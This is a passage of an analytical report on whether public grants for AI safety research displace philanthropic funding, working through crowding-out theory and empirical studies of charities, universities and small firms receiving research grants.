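Warm glow is probably weaker among the donors who matter most in AI safety. Professional grantmakers spend someone else's money, and many come from a tradition in which donors are supposed to ignore who gets the credit. But institutions have motives with much the same effect. A new foundation may want a programme with its own name on it, or a say in which research agendas survive, and a government grant gives it neither. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) point out in *Why Do People Give?* that with warm glow, the rate of crowding out depends on how much other people already give, so a rate that holds for a £27 million programme may not hold for one ten times larger.

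The theorem also assumes that public and private money buy the same thing. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, shows that government spending no longer displaces private giving dollar for dollar when people have different preferences over different public goods. If a ministry pays for tests of models before release, a foundation that cares about theoretical alignment work still has reason to fund it.

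A funder that supports several kinds of work can still spread displacement from one to another. Faias and colleagues describe one donor who supports A, another who supports B, and a third who supports both. If income shifts from the A donor to the B donor, the third donor moves gifts from B to A, and both totals stay the same. Coefficient Giving could have a similar effect because it funds many kinds of safety work. If a government paid for more interpretability research, Coefficient could shift its own money to evaluation. Interpretability would then gain less than the government spent, though the field as a whole would lose no funding.

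### What each budget rule implies

A philanthropy does not choose between research and its own consumption, but it does choose between AI safety and other causes, and the algebra carries over. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods*, a set of lecture notes, derives the response of a sole contributor. When outsiders pay for the public programme, it comes to

β = −R / (R + A)

Here R is how quickly extra safety research loses value as the total grows, and A is how quickly the funder's other uses for money lose value as they get more. If R and A are equal, as in the worked example with a single donor, β is −0.5. If A is three times R, β is −0.25.

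A funder with a fixed sum for AI safety has no other use for the money, so A is in effect infinite and β is zero. If a government pays for a project on the funder's list, the funder moves to the next one. Jan Beckers's planned €50 million fund should behave like this. Macroscopic probably won't, at least not fully, because it could move the money to the other causes under its annual ceiling. A one-off fund like the Frontier Model Forum's would last longer, so an evaluator who looked at one year's spending would record a fall that would be made up in later years.

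For a funder with a bar, β can reach −1. The bar stands for what a dollar can achieve elsewhere, and if that stays the same however much the funder spends there, A is zero. Suppose such a funder has eight proposals of $10 million each, and five of them clear the bar, so it spends $50 million. What happens next depends on which projects the government picks:

- If it pays for two of the five, the funder spends $30 million and sends $20 million to another cause. β = −1.
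- If it pays for two of the three that missed the bar, the funder still spends $50 million. β = 0.
- If all eight clear the bar but the funder's staff have time to investigate only five, the government can pay for two of those five and the staff will turn to two others. The funder again spends $50 million, and β = 0.

Coefficient fits the last case because it is short of grantmakers, but that could change quickly if it hires well. A government that avoids displacement by funding weaker proposals is buying research that an experienced funder thought not worth the money. Public spending may also affect which proposals clear the private funder's bar, even when the two funders back different projects, because extra work on a problem may be worth less once the government has paid for a lot of it.

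Funders who give on the condition that others do can push β above zero. If government money qualified for Jaan Tallinn's match on the inspections prize and no one else was going to give, $10 million from the government would bring in $5 million from Tallinn, and β would be +0.5. If other funders were going to put in $10 million anyway, Tallinn's share would already be at its maximum, and the government's money would bring in nothing more from him. The match might then displace money, since other donors might give less once they saw the target met.

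The mostly anonymous donors behind Longview and Astralis are harder to predict. Warm glow may matter more to them than to Coefficient. They may also follow government funding less closely than a professional grantmaker does, which would make them slower to withdraw.

### When one funder dominates

Classic crowding out requires donors to notice the public grant. Andreoni and Payne (2010), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, point out that American donors may not be able to see a charity's government grants until after they have given, when its tax filing comes out. But Coefficient, which supplies at least half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, can ask an applicant what other funding it has.

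Public money can also displace private funding before the grant exists. If a ministry announces that it will call for interpretability proposals in the spring, a large funder can leave interpretability out of its own plans that autumn. Private spending then drops before any public money is spent, and a comparison of the years before and after the award will miss part of the drop. An experiment reported in *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology* found a similar effect among individuals, who gave less to a shared project when they knew that the government would tax them to provide it if their gifts fell short.

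A large funder might go further and hold back deliberately so that the government has to pay. Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, studied what happens when one contributor can commit to a gift before the other decides. Suppose Coefficient on its own would want $1,000 million of safety research and a government on its own would want $400 million. If the government commits first, Coefficient tops up its contribution to reach $1,000 million. If Coefficient commits first, it can give the full $1,000 million, or give nothing and let the government provide $400 million. If benefits are logarithmic, the first contributor does better by giving nothing whenever the second would provide more than 1/e, or about 37%, of what the first would. Here the government would provide 40%, so Coefficient gives nothing, and the total is $600 million lower than if the government had committed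 first.

The entire British pledge is about 16% of what Coefficient plans to commit this year, so on this formula the temptation would not be strong enough. The temptation also depends on the government stepping in to fill the gap, and little in how the Treasury sets budgets suggests that it would. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) found in a laboratory test that giving in sequence reduced the total, as Varian predicted. But second movers sometimes punished a stingy first mover by giving less than was in their own interest, and first movers gave more as a result. A philanthropy that needs to work with ministries for years has similar reasons to avoid being caught shirking.

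Concentrated funding also has an advantage. If the worked example has n identical donors and other people pay the tax, each public dollar adds 1/(n + 1) dollars of research, which is 50 cents with one donor, 33 cents with two and 10 cents with nine. Each donor treats the grant as a windfall and cuts back, so total cuts are larger when there are more donors. A field with a single large funder may therefore gain more research from a public grant than a field with many small ones, although the result depends on one organisation's judgement, and an evaluator could be badly wrong about what it will decide.

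### Funging and leverage

Some donors already estimate how other funders will react before making a grant. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good, has shaped much of AI safety philanthropy, and its donors ask what would have happened without their gift. They call the share of a grant that only frees another funder's money "funging", from "fungible", and the money that a grant brings in from others "leverage".

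*Revisiting leverage* (2018) illustrates the charity evaluator GiveWell's method with a charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. Together, the charity and the government save 1,000 lives. Without the charity's spending, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

| Method | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
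|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs equally | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10 |
| Discount the government's costs by half | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count the charity's costs, subtract what the government gave up | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

GiveWell moved to the last method in 2017 because it tracks what the charity's own money changed, but the method requires GiveWell to guess how other funders would behave. For the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets, GiveWell put the chance that a typical extra distribution would go unfunded without the charity at about 40%. For a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs, it thought the chance was about 70%, because fewer other funders support that work. Some of the evidence was direct, because GiveWell could see how many of the distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had turned down were picked up by other funders. Checking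 what happened to rejected proposals would suit AI safety well, since Coefficient and the public funds both keep records of them.

GiveWell cut its estimate of the Against Malaria Foundation's cost-effectiveness by only 20%, although it thought displacement more likely than not. It assumed that the other funders would spend their freed money on something useful, if less so than bednets. If displacement explained the whole cut and had a 60% chance of happening, that money would be worth about two thirds as much as money spent on bednets, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.8. Leverage could matter more. A deworming charity that relied on donated drugs and government staff looked twice as cost-effective as it did when GiveWell counted all costs equally.

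A government can do the same calculation with the roles reversed. Suppose it gives $1 million to a safety project that a philanthropy had a 60% chance of funding. On average, the grant frees $600,000 of the philanthropy's money. If the philanthropy spends this on another safety project that is 80% as good, β is zero, and the grant does 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88% of the good it appeared to do. If the money goes to malaria nets instead, β is −0.6 and safety research gains $400,000. An effective altruist would still credit the government with the lives the nets saved, but a ministry with a mandate for AI safety would not, so they could disagree about whether the programme had worked even if they agreed on where the money went.

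GiveWell warns that these estimates involve more guesswork than most of its work and cover only the short term. They leave out the possibility that a philanthropy funds something new to show that it works, then hands it over to a government. In that case, the philanthropy's withdrawal would mean its plan had succeeded.

### Would the money leave the field?

People who expect private funders to withdraw can point out that the neutrality theorem fits AI safety donors better than almost any others. It fits the Red Cross badly because millions of its donors enjoy giving and never read its accounts. Coefficient's staff do read the accounts, and they try to care about outcomes regardless of who pays for them. Coefficient also has good alternatives in global health. Funders of this kind have reacted to public money before, in both directions. When the United States cut foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell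 (2025) funded early work for malaria drug campaigns in six countries so that the campaigns could still go ahead. It paid part of the cost of the campaign itself in only one country, because Washington restored funding for the others in time. If private funders step in when governments withdraw and pull back when they return, we should expect a new public programme for AI safety to lead them to move some of their money elsewhere.

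The same episode also supports the other side, because GiveWell's mandate left the money it did not spend on those campaigns available for other health programmes. Donors who ask where a dollar does most good will move it to the next best use, and for someone who thinks advanced AI is among the largest risks in the world, that is often another AI safety project. Coefficient is short of staff, so it also has a queue of good proposals to fund. The whole British pledge is less than a tenth of what philanthropies plan to spend on the field this year, so R, the speed at which extra research loses value, should barely change. Governments may also free some of grantmakers' time, the scarcest resource, by reviewing proposals that Coefficient would otherwise have to read.

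For the next year or two, Coefficient and funders whose money is tied to AI safety seem more likely to reallocate the freed money within the field than to withdraw it. Most of the evidence for this is what Coefficient said about itself while recruiting, so a cautious evaluator would allow for some withdrawal. Withdrawal would become more likely if Coefficient hired enough grantmakers to clear its queue, or if public spending grew to several times its present size and funded all the projects that meet funders' standards. It would also become more likely if Moskovitz and Tuna came to think that governments were handling the problem, because they could then cut the budget even if Coefficient still had a queue of good proposals.

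## Check the evidence on donors to nonprofits and universities

Philanthropies pay for AI safety research mostly through nonprofits and universities. Economists have measured how public grants affect the private income of both, and found opposite effects. American charities lost about 75 cents in donations for each dollar of government grants, while American universities gained about 33 cents from other sources for each federal research dollar. At face value, a grant dollar adds about 25 cents to a charity's total funding and $1.33 to a university's, so an evaluator who uses the wrong estimate could be off by a factor of five.

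### Charities that stop asking

The best-known estimate for charities comes from Andreoni and Payne, who followed 8,062 American social-service charities through their tax returns from 1985 to 2002. The average charity received $787,000 a year in donations and $905,000 in government grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising. A plain fixed-effects regression gives β = +0.025, which looks like no reaction. But events such as natural disasters can raise both grants and donations, which biases this estimate upward. To remove the bias, they used the seniority of each state's members of Congress as an instrument. Seniority affects how much public money reaches a state's charities, but it should have little effect on whether someone gives to a food bank. With the instrument, β falls to −0.76.

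They then worked out whether donors or charities had caused the fall, using three estimates:

- A = −0.757, the change in donations per grant dollar
- B = 5.64, the donations that an extra dollar of fundraising brings in
- C = −0.141, the change in fundraising spending per grant dollar

The cut in fundraising changes donations by B × C = −0.80 per grant dollar. The remainder, A − B × C, is the donors' own reaction, about +0.04. So a $10,000 grant led the average charity to spend $1,410 less on fundraising, which cost it about $8,000 in gifts, while donors independently gave about $400 more. Including the $1,410 it saved, the charity had $3,840 more to spend on its work.

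Charities have reasons to save a dollar on fundraising even when that dollar would have raised more than five. Their managers can't keep any of the surplus, and many regard fundraising as a necessary evil and stop when they reach the year's target. Watchdogs that rate charities also mark down those with high fundraising costs.

The instrument is the weak point. Its F-statistic is 7.13, and economists usually want one above 10 as evidence that the instrument shifts public funding strongly. Seniority also has an unexpected effect: an extra year of Democratic experience in a state's delegation lowered the average grant by about $3,600. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members may steer money into programmes that bypass charities, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. The margin of error on β runs from about −1.3 to −0.2, so the difference between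 the 72% in their working paper and the 76% in the published tables is unimportant, and the donors' own reaction, estimated at +0.04, could easily be a modest withdrawal.

The estimate also depends on which charities are included. Leaving out crime and legal charities makes β −0.55. Adding environmental charities makes it −1.26, because of one subgroup that works on natural resources. Fundraising accounts for at least 72% of the fall in every version, so the finding that charities cause much of their own crowding out is more robust than the estimate of total crowding out.

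Results from other studies of charities vary widely. In a 2017 meta-analysis, De Wit and Bekkers found that about two thirds of published estimates were negative, meaning that private giving fell as public funding rose. In laboratory experiments, private giving fell by an average of 64 cents per public dollar, while in studies of real donations it rose by an average of 6 cents. Many of the studies of real donations did not use an instrumental variable, so part of the gap is probably the bias that Andreoni and Payne were trying to remove. The rest may come from the laboratory setting, where subjects know exactly how much the government has given and no fundraiser asks them to donate.

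### What Canadian foundations did

American tax returns lump a neighbour's cheque together with a foundation's grant, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in AI safety. Canadian returns separate them. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, used returns from 1994 to 2008 for 12,202 welfare and community charities outside Quebec. Their instruments were again political, based on how long each province's federal members of parliament had served and for which party. They tried four sets of instruments, which gave these results:

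| Source of private money | Average per charity (Canadian $) | Share of private money | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts with a tax receipt, mostly from individuals | 21,000 | 43% | −0.19 to −0.36 |
| Galas, sponsored events and similar | 15,000 | 30% | −0.27 to −0.55 |
| Foundations and other charities | 14,000 | 27% | −0.15 to −0.30 |
| All private giving | 49,000 | 100% | −0.83 to −0.98 |

Foundations and other charities supplied 27% of the private money and accounted for 17% to 33% of the fall, depending on the instruments. They cut back roughly in proportion to what they gave. Andreoni and Payne argue that these donors' reasons differed from those of individuals. People who give directly know little about a charity and may take a government grant as a sign of quality. A foundation has usually seen the accounts already, so it learns from the grant only that its own money is less needed.

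The evidence for that difference is weaker than the argument for it. At the high estimate of −0.30, foundations' withdrawal explains 14 cents of the drop and charities' reduced fundraising explains 16 cents. At −0.17, withdrawal explains only 1 cent. The returns also don't show which donors a charity's fundraising was aimed at. Andreoni and Payne had to assume that charities divided their fundraising so that the last dollar spent on each source raised the same amount, and they admit that long relationships with donors make this doubtful.

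The role of fundraising is also less certain in Canada than in the United States. Andreoni and Payne used the most statistically significant of their four estimates, a cut of 22 cents in fundraising per grant dollar. With their figure of $5.11 raised per fundraising dollar, that cut would explain more than the whole fall in donations. The other three estimates, cuts of 2, 10 and 20 cents, would explain about 12%, 61% and 104% of the fall.

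Accounts of this study also disagree about whether the foundations' money is lost. In the 2011 version, *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, which covered about 6,000 charities, the authors wrote that only the fall in event income, about half the total, was a potential loss to charity as a whole. In the abstract of the 2013 version, they described the foundations' part, about a third, as the potential loss, but in the conclusion they wrote that this third would probably stay in the charitable sector. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, put crowding out at close to 100% and attributed 64% of it to fundraising, but did not say where the foundations' money went.

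The 2013 conclusion makes the most sense because a foundation has already set its money aside for charity, so money it doesn't give to one charity can go to another.

A larger and more recent Canadian study, Devlin and Planatscher's *Crowding Out of Private Contributions by Government Funding* (2025), examined 96,849 charities of all kinds from 2003 to 2017 and found that government funding had no effect on donations to most of them. For charities serving Indigenous people, each public dollar reduced donations by 7 cents. Education charities that did not primarily serve Indigenous people received 18 cents more in donations per federal dollar. Of these results, the one for education charities is the closest to research.

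This study is weak evidence against the near-100% estimate, for two reasons. It counts only gifts with a tax receipt, so it leaves out money from foundations and fundraising events, which accounted for more than half of the fall in some earlier results. It also uses each charity's past government funding as its instrument, and compares charities with one another instead of following each one over time. A charity that has won grants for ten years probably differs from one that never has in ways that donors notice. When Devlin and Planatscher replaced that instrument with the charity's rank by government funding, the result for most charities changed.

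### Small British charities that won a grant

The evidence from Britain is more encouraging for small organisations. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, studied 5,071 applications to the National Lottery's largest grant programme for charities, nearly all from 2002 to 2005. The median grant was about £139,000. Assessors scored every proposal, but committees made the final choice and sometimes rejected a proposal that had scored higher than one they funded, so the researchers could not use a regression discontinuity. Instead, they compared how winners' and losers' incomes changed, then repeated the comparison for the applications that could have gone either way. The two groups' incomes had grown at the same pace before the decisions, which makes the comparison fairly convincing.

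For charities with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each pound of grant raised total income by £1.005 over five years, so β was almost exactly zero. For those with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million, it raised total income by £1.64, so β was +0.64. The second result is only suggestive, because it is significant at the 10% level in the full sample, and among the borderline applications β falls to between +0.11 and +0.50 and could be due to chance. For larger charities, the grants were too small relative to income to measure any effect.

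The study is also limited as a source for estimating β because charities reported only their total income, so some of the extra money at medium-sized charities may have come from other public bodies. But the estimates may understate the benefit, because they leave out charities that closed. Winners were about 27% less likely than similar losers to stop reporting any income, which usually means a charity has shut down.

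These charities probably did better than the American ones for two reasons. Most grants paid for a new activity, such as an advice service, which the charity might not have sought other money for. Grants to the smaller charities were also large enough to change what they could do. The median grant to a charity in the £10,000 to £100,000 group was more than twice its annual income.

A government grant can work as seed money. Suppose a testing laboratory needs $10 million to open and no donor will pay for all of it. If each donor expects the others to hold back, nobody gives. A government grant of $3 million makes the target look reachable. According to Andreoni, professional fundraisers follow the same logic and usually raise about 30% of the target from a few large donors before they announce a campaign.

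Heutel suggested in 2009 that newer charities may also gain more from a grant's value as a signal, because donors know less about them. Andreoni and colleagues found in the lottery data that charities less than ten years old did benefit more. But size made a bigger difference than age, so seed money may matter at least as much as the signal.

### Universities

Research on universities has mostly found crowding in. Payne's 2001 study of American research universities estimated that after 1980, each additional federal research dollar brought in another 64 to 68 cents in private donations. The effect did not differ significantly between public and private universities. The study measured donations to the university, which can pay for scholarships and buildings as well as research, so its estimate is not a β for research spending, even if the grants prompted every gift.

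The most useful study for AI safety is by Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood (2009), in *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, because it measures research spending and compares different kinds of university. It covers 272 American universities from 1998 to 2006. Federal money for life sciences there comes mainly from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which consists of separate institutes for cancer, ageing, eye disease and so on. Congress sets each institute's budget, and universities specialise in different diseases. This gave them an instrument, which for each university and year is

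predicted funding = 1997 funding × Σ (share from each institute in 1997 × growth of that institute's budget since 1997)

Suppose a university received $10 million in 1997, 60% from the cancer institute and 40% from the eye institute. If the institutes' budgets then grow by 50% and 25%, the university's predicted funding is 10 × (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.25) = $14 million. The prediction does not depend on anything the university did after 1997, such as hiring a star professor, that might attract both federal and private money. It also tracks actual federal funding closely, with an F-statistic of 244.

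A simple comparison across universities gives β = +0.47. Comparing each university with itself lowers this to +0.31, and the instrument gives +0.33. The gain was larger at less prominent universities:

- 19 cents per federal dollar at universities that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked in its top 50, and 46 cents elsewhere
- 32 cents at universities that award doctorates in science and engineering, and $1.05 at those that don't
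- 21 cents at the third of universities with the most federal money in 1998, and 91 cents at the third with the least, though the last figure is imprecise

Blume-Kohout and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence that NIH grants act as a signal. A top-ranked university is already known for good research, so another grant adds little information. A grant to an obscure university shows that NIH's reviewers, who read proposals closely, judged its work worth funding. They note that they could not separate this explanation from a simpler one, in which the grant buys equipment and skills that make the university more productive, because that would also help a small department more than a large one.

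Their estimate has three weaknesses. First, "non-federal" money includes state government money and the university's own funds as well as gifts and industry contracts. If a university tops up a federal grant from its own budget, that counts as crowding in even though no outside funder has given anything. Second, the effect was no longer significant when they estimated percentage changes instead of dollars, for the 179 universities where this was possible. Third, Congress may raise the cancer institute's budget in the same years that cancer charities raise more money. They tested for such a common cause by checking whether drug companies started more trials in the same diseases, and found no link. That is reassuring about industry, but it is weaker evidence about charities, whose donors respond to the same public campaigns as Congress.

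National totals give a smaller figure. Diamond (1999) used American data from 1953 to 1995 and found that each federal dollar for basic science was associated with 8 cents more in academic spending. The estimate does not correct for factors that could affect both.

Individual researchers may also replace one source of funding with another. Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won a standard NIH grant with those who narrowly lost. The winners published only slightly more. Jacob and Lefgren suggested that the losers had found money elsewhere. If so, many of the winners could have done the same, and the grant displaced money that other funders would have given them. The comparison measured publications, so it supports displacement only indirectly. The extra money may also have bought little research, or researchers close to the cut-off may already have had enough funding.

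### Why the two sets of results differ

Payne worked on studies on both sides of this disagreement and used instrumental variables in both cases, so differences in technique or attitude between research groups are unlikely to explain it. The ranges below show roughly where the true value would lie if each study's assumptions held. Where a study published no overall standard error, the range covers its different estimates.

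| Study | Recipients | What counts as private money | β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Payne | US social-service charities | Gifts from people, companies and foundations | −0.76 | −1.3 to −0.2 |
| Andreoni and Payne | Canadian welfare and community charities | The same, plus fundraising events | −0.83 to −0.98 | −1.6 to −0.3 |
| Devlin and Planatscher | Most Canadian charities | Gifts with a tax receipt | 0 | changes with the instrument |
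| Andreoni and colleagues | UK charities, £10,000 to £100,000 | All other income, including public grants | 0.00 | −0.3 to +0.3 |
| Andreoni and colleagues | UK charities, £100,000 to £1 million | All other income, including public grants | +0.64 | −0.1 to +1.4 |
| Blume-Kohout and colleagues | US universities, life sciences | All non-federal money, including the university's own | +0.33 | +0.2 to +0.5 |
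| Payne (2001) | US research universities | Donations | +0.64 to +0.68 | |

Part of the difference is real, because charities and universities behave differently after they win a grant. A charity's director has one budget to fill and can stop fundraising once it is full. A university has hundreds of researchers who each want a bigger laboratory, and one professor's federal grant doesn't make the others less eager to find money. Many universities also have permanent fundraising staff, who would have little reason to stop because one department won more grants.

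The instruments also explain some of the difference between the charity and university estimates. In the American charity data, the instrument moved the estimate from +0.03 to −0.76, so the result depends almost entirely on a weak instrument. In the university data, the instrument moved the estimate only from +0.31 to +0.33. Each estimate also reflects only the effect of the money its instrument shifts. The seniority of politicians may shift grants for routine services, while the NIH budget shifts research grants that experts have reviewed, and donors may well respond differently to the two kinds of grant.

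How studies define private money shifts their results in the same direction. The charity studies with the largest crowding out count only gifts. The studies that find crowding in, except Payne's, use a broader measure that can include other public money or the recipient's own money. So even with a β of +0.33 on the university measure, the response among foundations could be smaller or even slightly negative.

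For AI safety, how recipients operate matters more than whether they are legally charities or universities. A safety nonprofit with ambitious researchers and many unfunded projects may behave more like a university department than a food bank, while one with a fixed programme and a director who dislikes fundraising will behave like the American charities.

### The American science cuts as a test in reverse

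If public money displaces private money, private money should return when public money disappears. In 2025, the US government cancelled thousands of research grants from NIH and the National Science Foundation, often because of their subject, and these cuts are a promising natural experiment. If β is −0.76, other funders would replace 76 cents of every lost dollar, while if it is +0.33, universities would lose another 33 cents.

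The visible responses were small. The Spencer Foundation and three partner foundations offered bridge grants of up to $25,000 to researchers who had lost National Science Foundation grants for work on education. That can keep a project going for some months, but it doesn't replace a federal award that may be several hundred thousand dollars. After the government froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard, the university set aside $250 million of its own for research. That is at most 12 cents per frozen dollar, though the grants covered several years and Harvard's money was meant for one. The measure that Blume-Kohout and colleagues used would also count Harvard's $250 million as non-federal money, so it would show other funders replacing some federal money even if no foundation had given anything.

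Full replacement seems unlikely given the amounts involved. The federal government paid for about 60% of research spending at the universities in their data. Replacing 76% of a one-tenth cut in that funding would require all other funders together to spend about 11% more, and foundations are only some of those funders. Jacob and Lefgren's unsuccessful applicants may have found other money because only a few of them were looking at the time. When thousands of researchers lose grants in the same year, they compete for the same foundation money.

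Donors may also respond differently to a cut than to a new grant. They learn little about a researcher's ability when a government cancels a grant for political reasons, so a cut need not reverse the signal that a new grant provides. The laboratory and its staff already exist, which may make a rescue better value than a new project. Foundations often plan their spending a year or more ahead, so a response that took two years would not show up in the first. To estimate β from this episode, an evaluator would need to track foundations' total research spending over several years and subtract the increase they had already planned.

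AI safety also has the opposite balance of funding, with philanthropies supplying most of the money, so they could replace a lost public grant much more easily than foundations could replace lost public funding for American biomedical research. The foundations' modest response in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what Coefficient Giving would do if a government stopped funding AI safety, and weaker evidence about what it would do if one started.

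### What carries over to a safety nonprofit with one main donor

Suppose an AI safety nonprofit receives $2 million a year from a single foundation and then wins a government grant of $500,000. It has no galas or mailing list and raises money mostly through one proposal and some conversations with a grantmaker, so the American estimate that a dollar of fundraising brings in $5.64 means little here. If the director asks for $1.5 million next year, the nonprofit has cut its fundraising. If the director asks for $2 million and the foundation offers $1.5 million, the foundation has cut its giving. The accounts look the same in both cases, and β is −1 because private funding falls by the full amount of the grant.

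The director's temptation to stop at the target does carry over. It will be strongest at nonprofits that can't hire quickly enough to spend $2.5 million. A nonprofit with more good projects than money has reason to keep asking for the full amount, and its donor may agree.

The Canadian estimate for foundations and other charities is the closest thing to direct evidence of how donors respond, but it needs adjusting. Their giving fell by 15 to 30 cents per public dollar, and they supplied 27% of the recipient charities' private money. If a foundation that supplies all of a nonprofit's private money reacted in the same proportion, its giving would fall by about 0.15/0.27 to 0.30/0.27, or 55 cents to $1.10, per public dollar. In the example, the foundation would take back between $275,000 and the whole $500,000 or slightly more. This rough calculation assumes that a sole donor behaves like one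 of many. A sole donor may feel more responsible for keeping the nonprofit alive, or it may welcome the chance to make the nonprofit less dependent on it.

The charity studies rely on recipients' financial accounts, which would look the same whether the foundation then gave the $275,000 to another safety group or spent it on malaria nets. They are therefore better evidence of how a government grant changes the recipient's budget than of how much safety research it adds.

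The signal effect applies only partly to AI safety. A foundation that has funded a group for years and reads its reports will learn little from a ministry's approval. Donors who are new to the field know much less, and Anthropic's employees may soon be among the largest of them. A public grant could help them choose between groups they have never heard of. The results for less prominent universities suggest that little-known groups would benefit most, so a two-person nonprofit or a new laboratory at a minor university would probably gain more private money from a public grant than Redwood Research would. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to other safety groups, in which case it would not add to the total.

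The signal also depends on who reviews the proposals. NIH has judged proposals for decades, and other funders know how its reviewers work. A ministry that has just started an AI safety programme has no such record, so donors would learn less from its grants until some of the projects had succeeded.

For similar reasons, the 33 cents that universities gained is a poor forecast for a campus safety researcher. Life scientists can turn to disease charities, drug companies and state governments, while an alignment researcher has a handful of possible funders, most of whom already know the work. The university's own contribution may be a better guide. If a computer science department wins a public grant and then hires a second safety researcher from its own budget, the field gains new private money regardless of how philanthropies react.

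## Check the evidence on companies that receive public research grants

Economists have published dozens of studies of companies that receive public research grants, and their estimates of β range from −1 to +11. Unlike most charities and universities, companies can raise money from investors who expect a profit. Much of the variation in the estimates comes from differences in how easily the companies studied could have raised the money without the grant.

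### One American programme, two opposite results

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) gave about $2.5 billion in 2017 to American companies with fewer than 500 employees. Congress created it in 1982 and requires federal agencies to spend a fixed share of their outside research budgets on it. A company first applies for a Phase 1 grant, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, which pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Phase 1 winners can apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years. Companies do not have to put in any money of their own.

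*The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) found that SBIR grants replaced companies' own research spending dollar for dollar (β = −1) and did not increase employment. Companies that already did more research won more grants, so Wallsten estimated several equations together to separate the effect of grants on research from the effect of research on winning grants. The sample was 367 winners and 90 rejected applicants from 1990 to 1992, according to *Public Investment in Private R&D* (Howell, 2016).

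Sabrina Howell's own study of the programme, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014; final version published 2017), found much more favourable results. It used confidential Energy Department records of how officials ranked the applicants in each competition. A typical competition had about ten applicants and one or two grants. The officials ranked applicants without knowing how many grants there would be, so Howell could use a regression discontinuity, which compares companies just above and just below the cut-off. A Phase 1 grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and more than two-thirds of the gain came within two years. It also raised the chance that the company would earn any revenue from 52% to 63%.

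Phase 2 grants did far less than Phase 1 grants. Howell's estimates of their effect on venture capital were tiny or negative, but imprecise. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, also counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. A Phase 1 grant raised this measure by about 250% from an average of 12, and a Phase 2 grant doubled it from an average of 20. Phase 1 grants are smaller, so they did roughly ten times as much per dollar. Phase 2 grants had no detectable effect on jobs, revenue or wages. Too few companies applied for Phase 2 in each competition to compare those ranked just above and below the cutoff, so Howell compared winners with losers directly. That method should overstate the grants' benefits, because the winners were probably better companies to begin with.

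The likely reason is that Phase 2 came too late to matter to the most promising companies. Just over half of the Phase 1 winners that had raised venture capital did not apply for it.

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Wallsten | Howell |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Publicly traded, young, technology-intensive | Small energy companies, with a median age of six |
| Size of sample | 367 winners and 90 rejected applicants | More than 4,500 applicants |
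| Period | 1990–1992 | 1995–2013 |
| Outcome | Research that the company pays for itself | Venture capital, patents and revenue |
| Design | Several equations estimated together | Companies just above and below a cut-off |

The type of company probably matters most. Lach (2000) noted in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* that Wallsten's companies were publicly traded. They could therefore sell shares to pay for a good project, and a government grant gave them cheaper money for work they could already afford. Many of Howell's companies were less than a year old and had nothing yet to show investors.

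The two studies measure different outcomes, so both results could be true of the same company. Suppose a company receives a $150,000 grant, cuts its own research spending by $150,000 the following year, and raises venture capital a year after that. Wallsten's measure would show full crowding out, and Howell's would show a success.

Howell's result is an increase in the chance of getting venture capital, not a sum of money, so it is also not a β. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes electricity from ocean waves, raised $1.6 million from investors six months after it won a Phase 1 grant. If every extra deal were that size, an increase of nine percentage points would bring in 0.09 × $1.6 million = $144,000 per $150,000 grant, and β would be about +1. But one company's deal is a poor guide to the average, and investors' money pays for sales staff and offices as well as research. The calculation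 also leaves out any cut in the company's own spending, which Wallsten measured.

Howell's study has the stronger design. Wallsten had only 90 rejected applicants to show what the winners would have done without a grant, and his result depends on the assumptions behind his equations. Howell's result depends only on the cut-off being unrelated to the quality of the companies on either side of it. But her study provides little evidence about the wider market. She found no sign that winners took investors away from losers, and she did not measure whether total venture investment in energy rose.

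A third SBIR study suggests a way to reconcile them. Lerner compared companies that won grants between 1983 and 1985 with similar companies that did not. The winners grew faster, but according to Howell's 2016 summary, only companies with no earlier awards and in regions with a lot of venture capital did so. In Howell's own data, each earlier SBIR award also reduced the effect of a new one on patents by 20%. Seven companies in her records had each applied more than 50 times. Companies like these treat grants as regular income, and a government that keeps funding them should expect much less from its money than the averages suggest.

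### Does the money matter, or the approval?

A grant might attract investors to a company by showing that experts approved of it, or by paying for work that convinces investors. Results from American universities fitted the first explanation, but the evidence on start-ups favours the second.

Howell tested this with the officials' rankings. If officials could recognise promising companies, those they ranked higher should have done better later, apart from any effect of the grant itself. The rankings did not predict success, so a rational investor would learn nothing from the award. Nearly all of the 30 venture capitalists she interviewed agreed. She attributes the grant's effect to the prototype that Phase 1 pays for, which lets investors see that the technology works.

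The European Union's SME Instrument provided a more direct test. It gave small and medium-sized companies grants of €0.5 million to €2.5 million, averaging €1.6 million, to bring new products close to market. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2024) used the programme's rankings from 2014 to 2017, which cover 14,904 applications and 719 grants. About a third of the applicants scored well enough for a grant but missed out because the money had run out. They instead received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, that was meant to help them find other funding. Companies with only the certificate did no better afterwards than companies with neither a certificate nor a grant.

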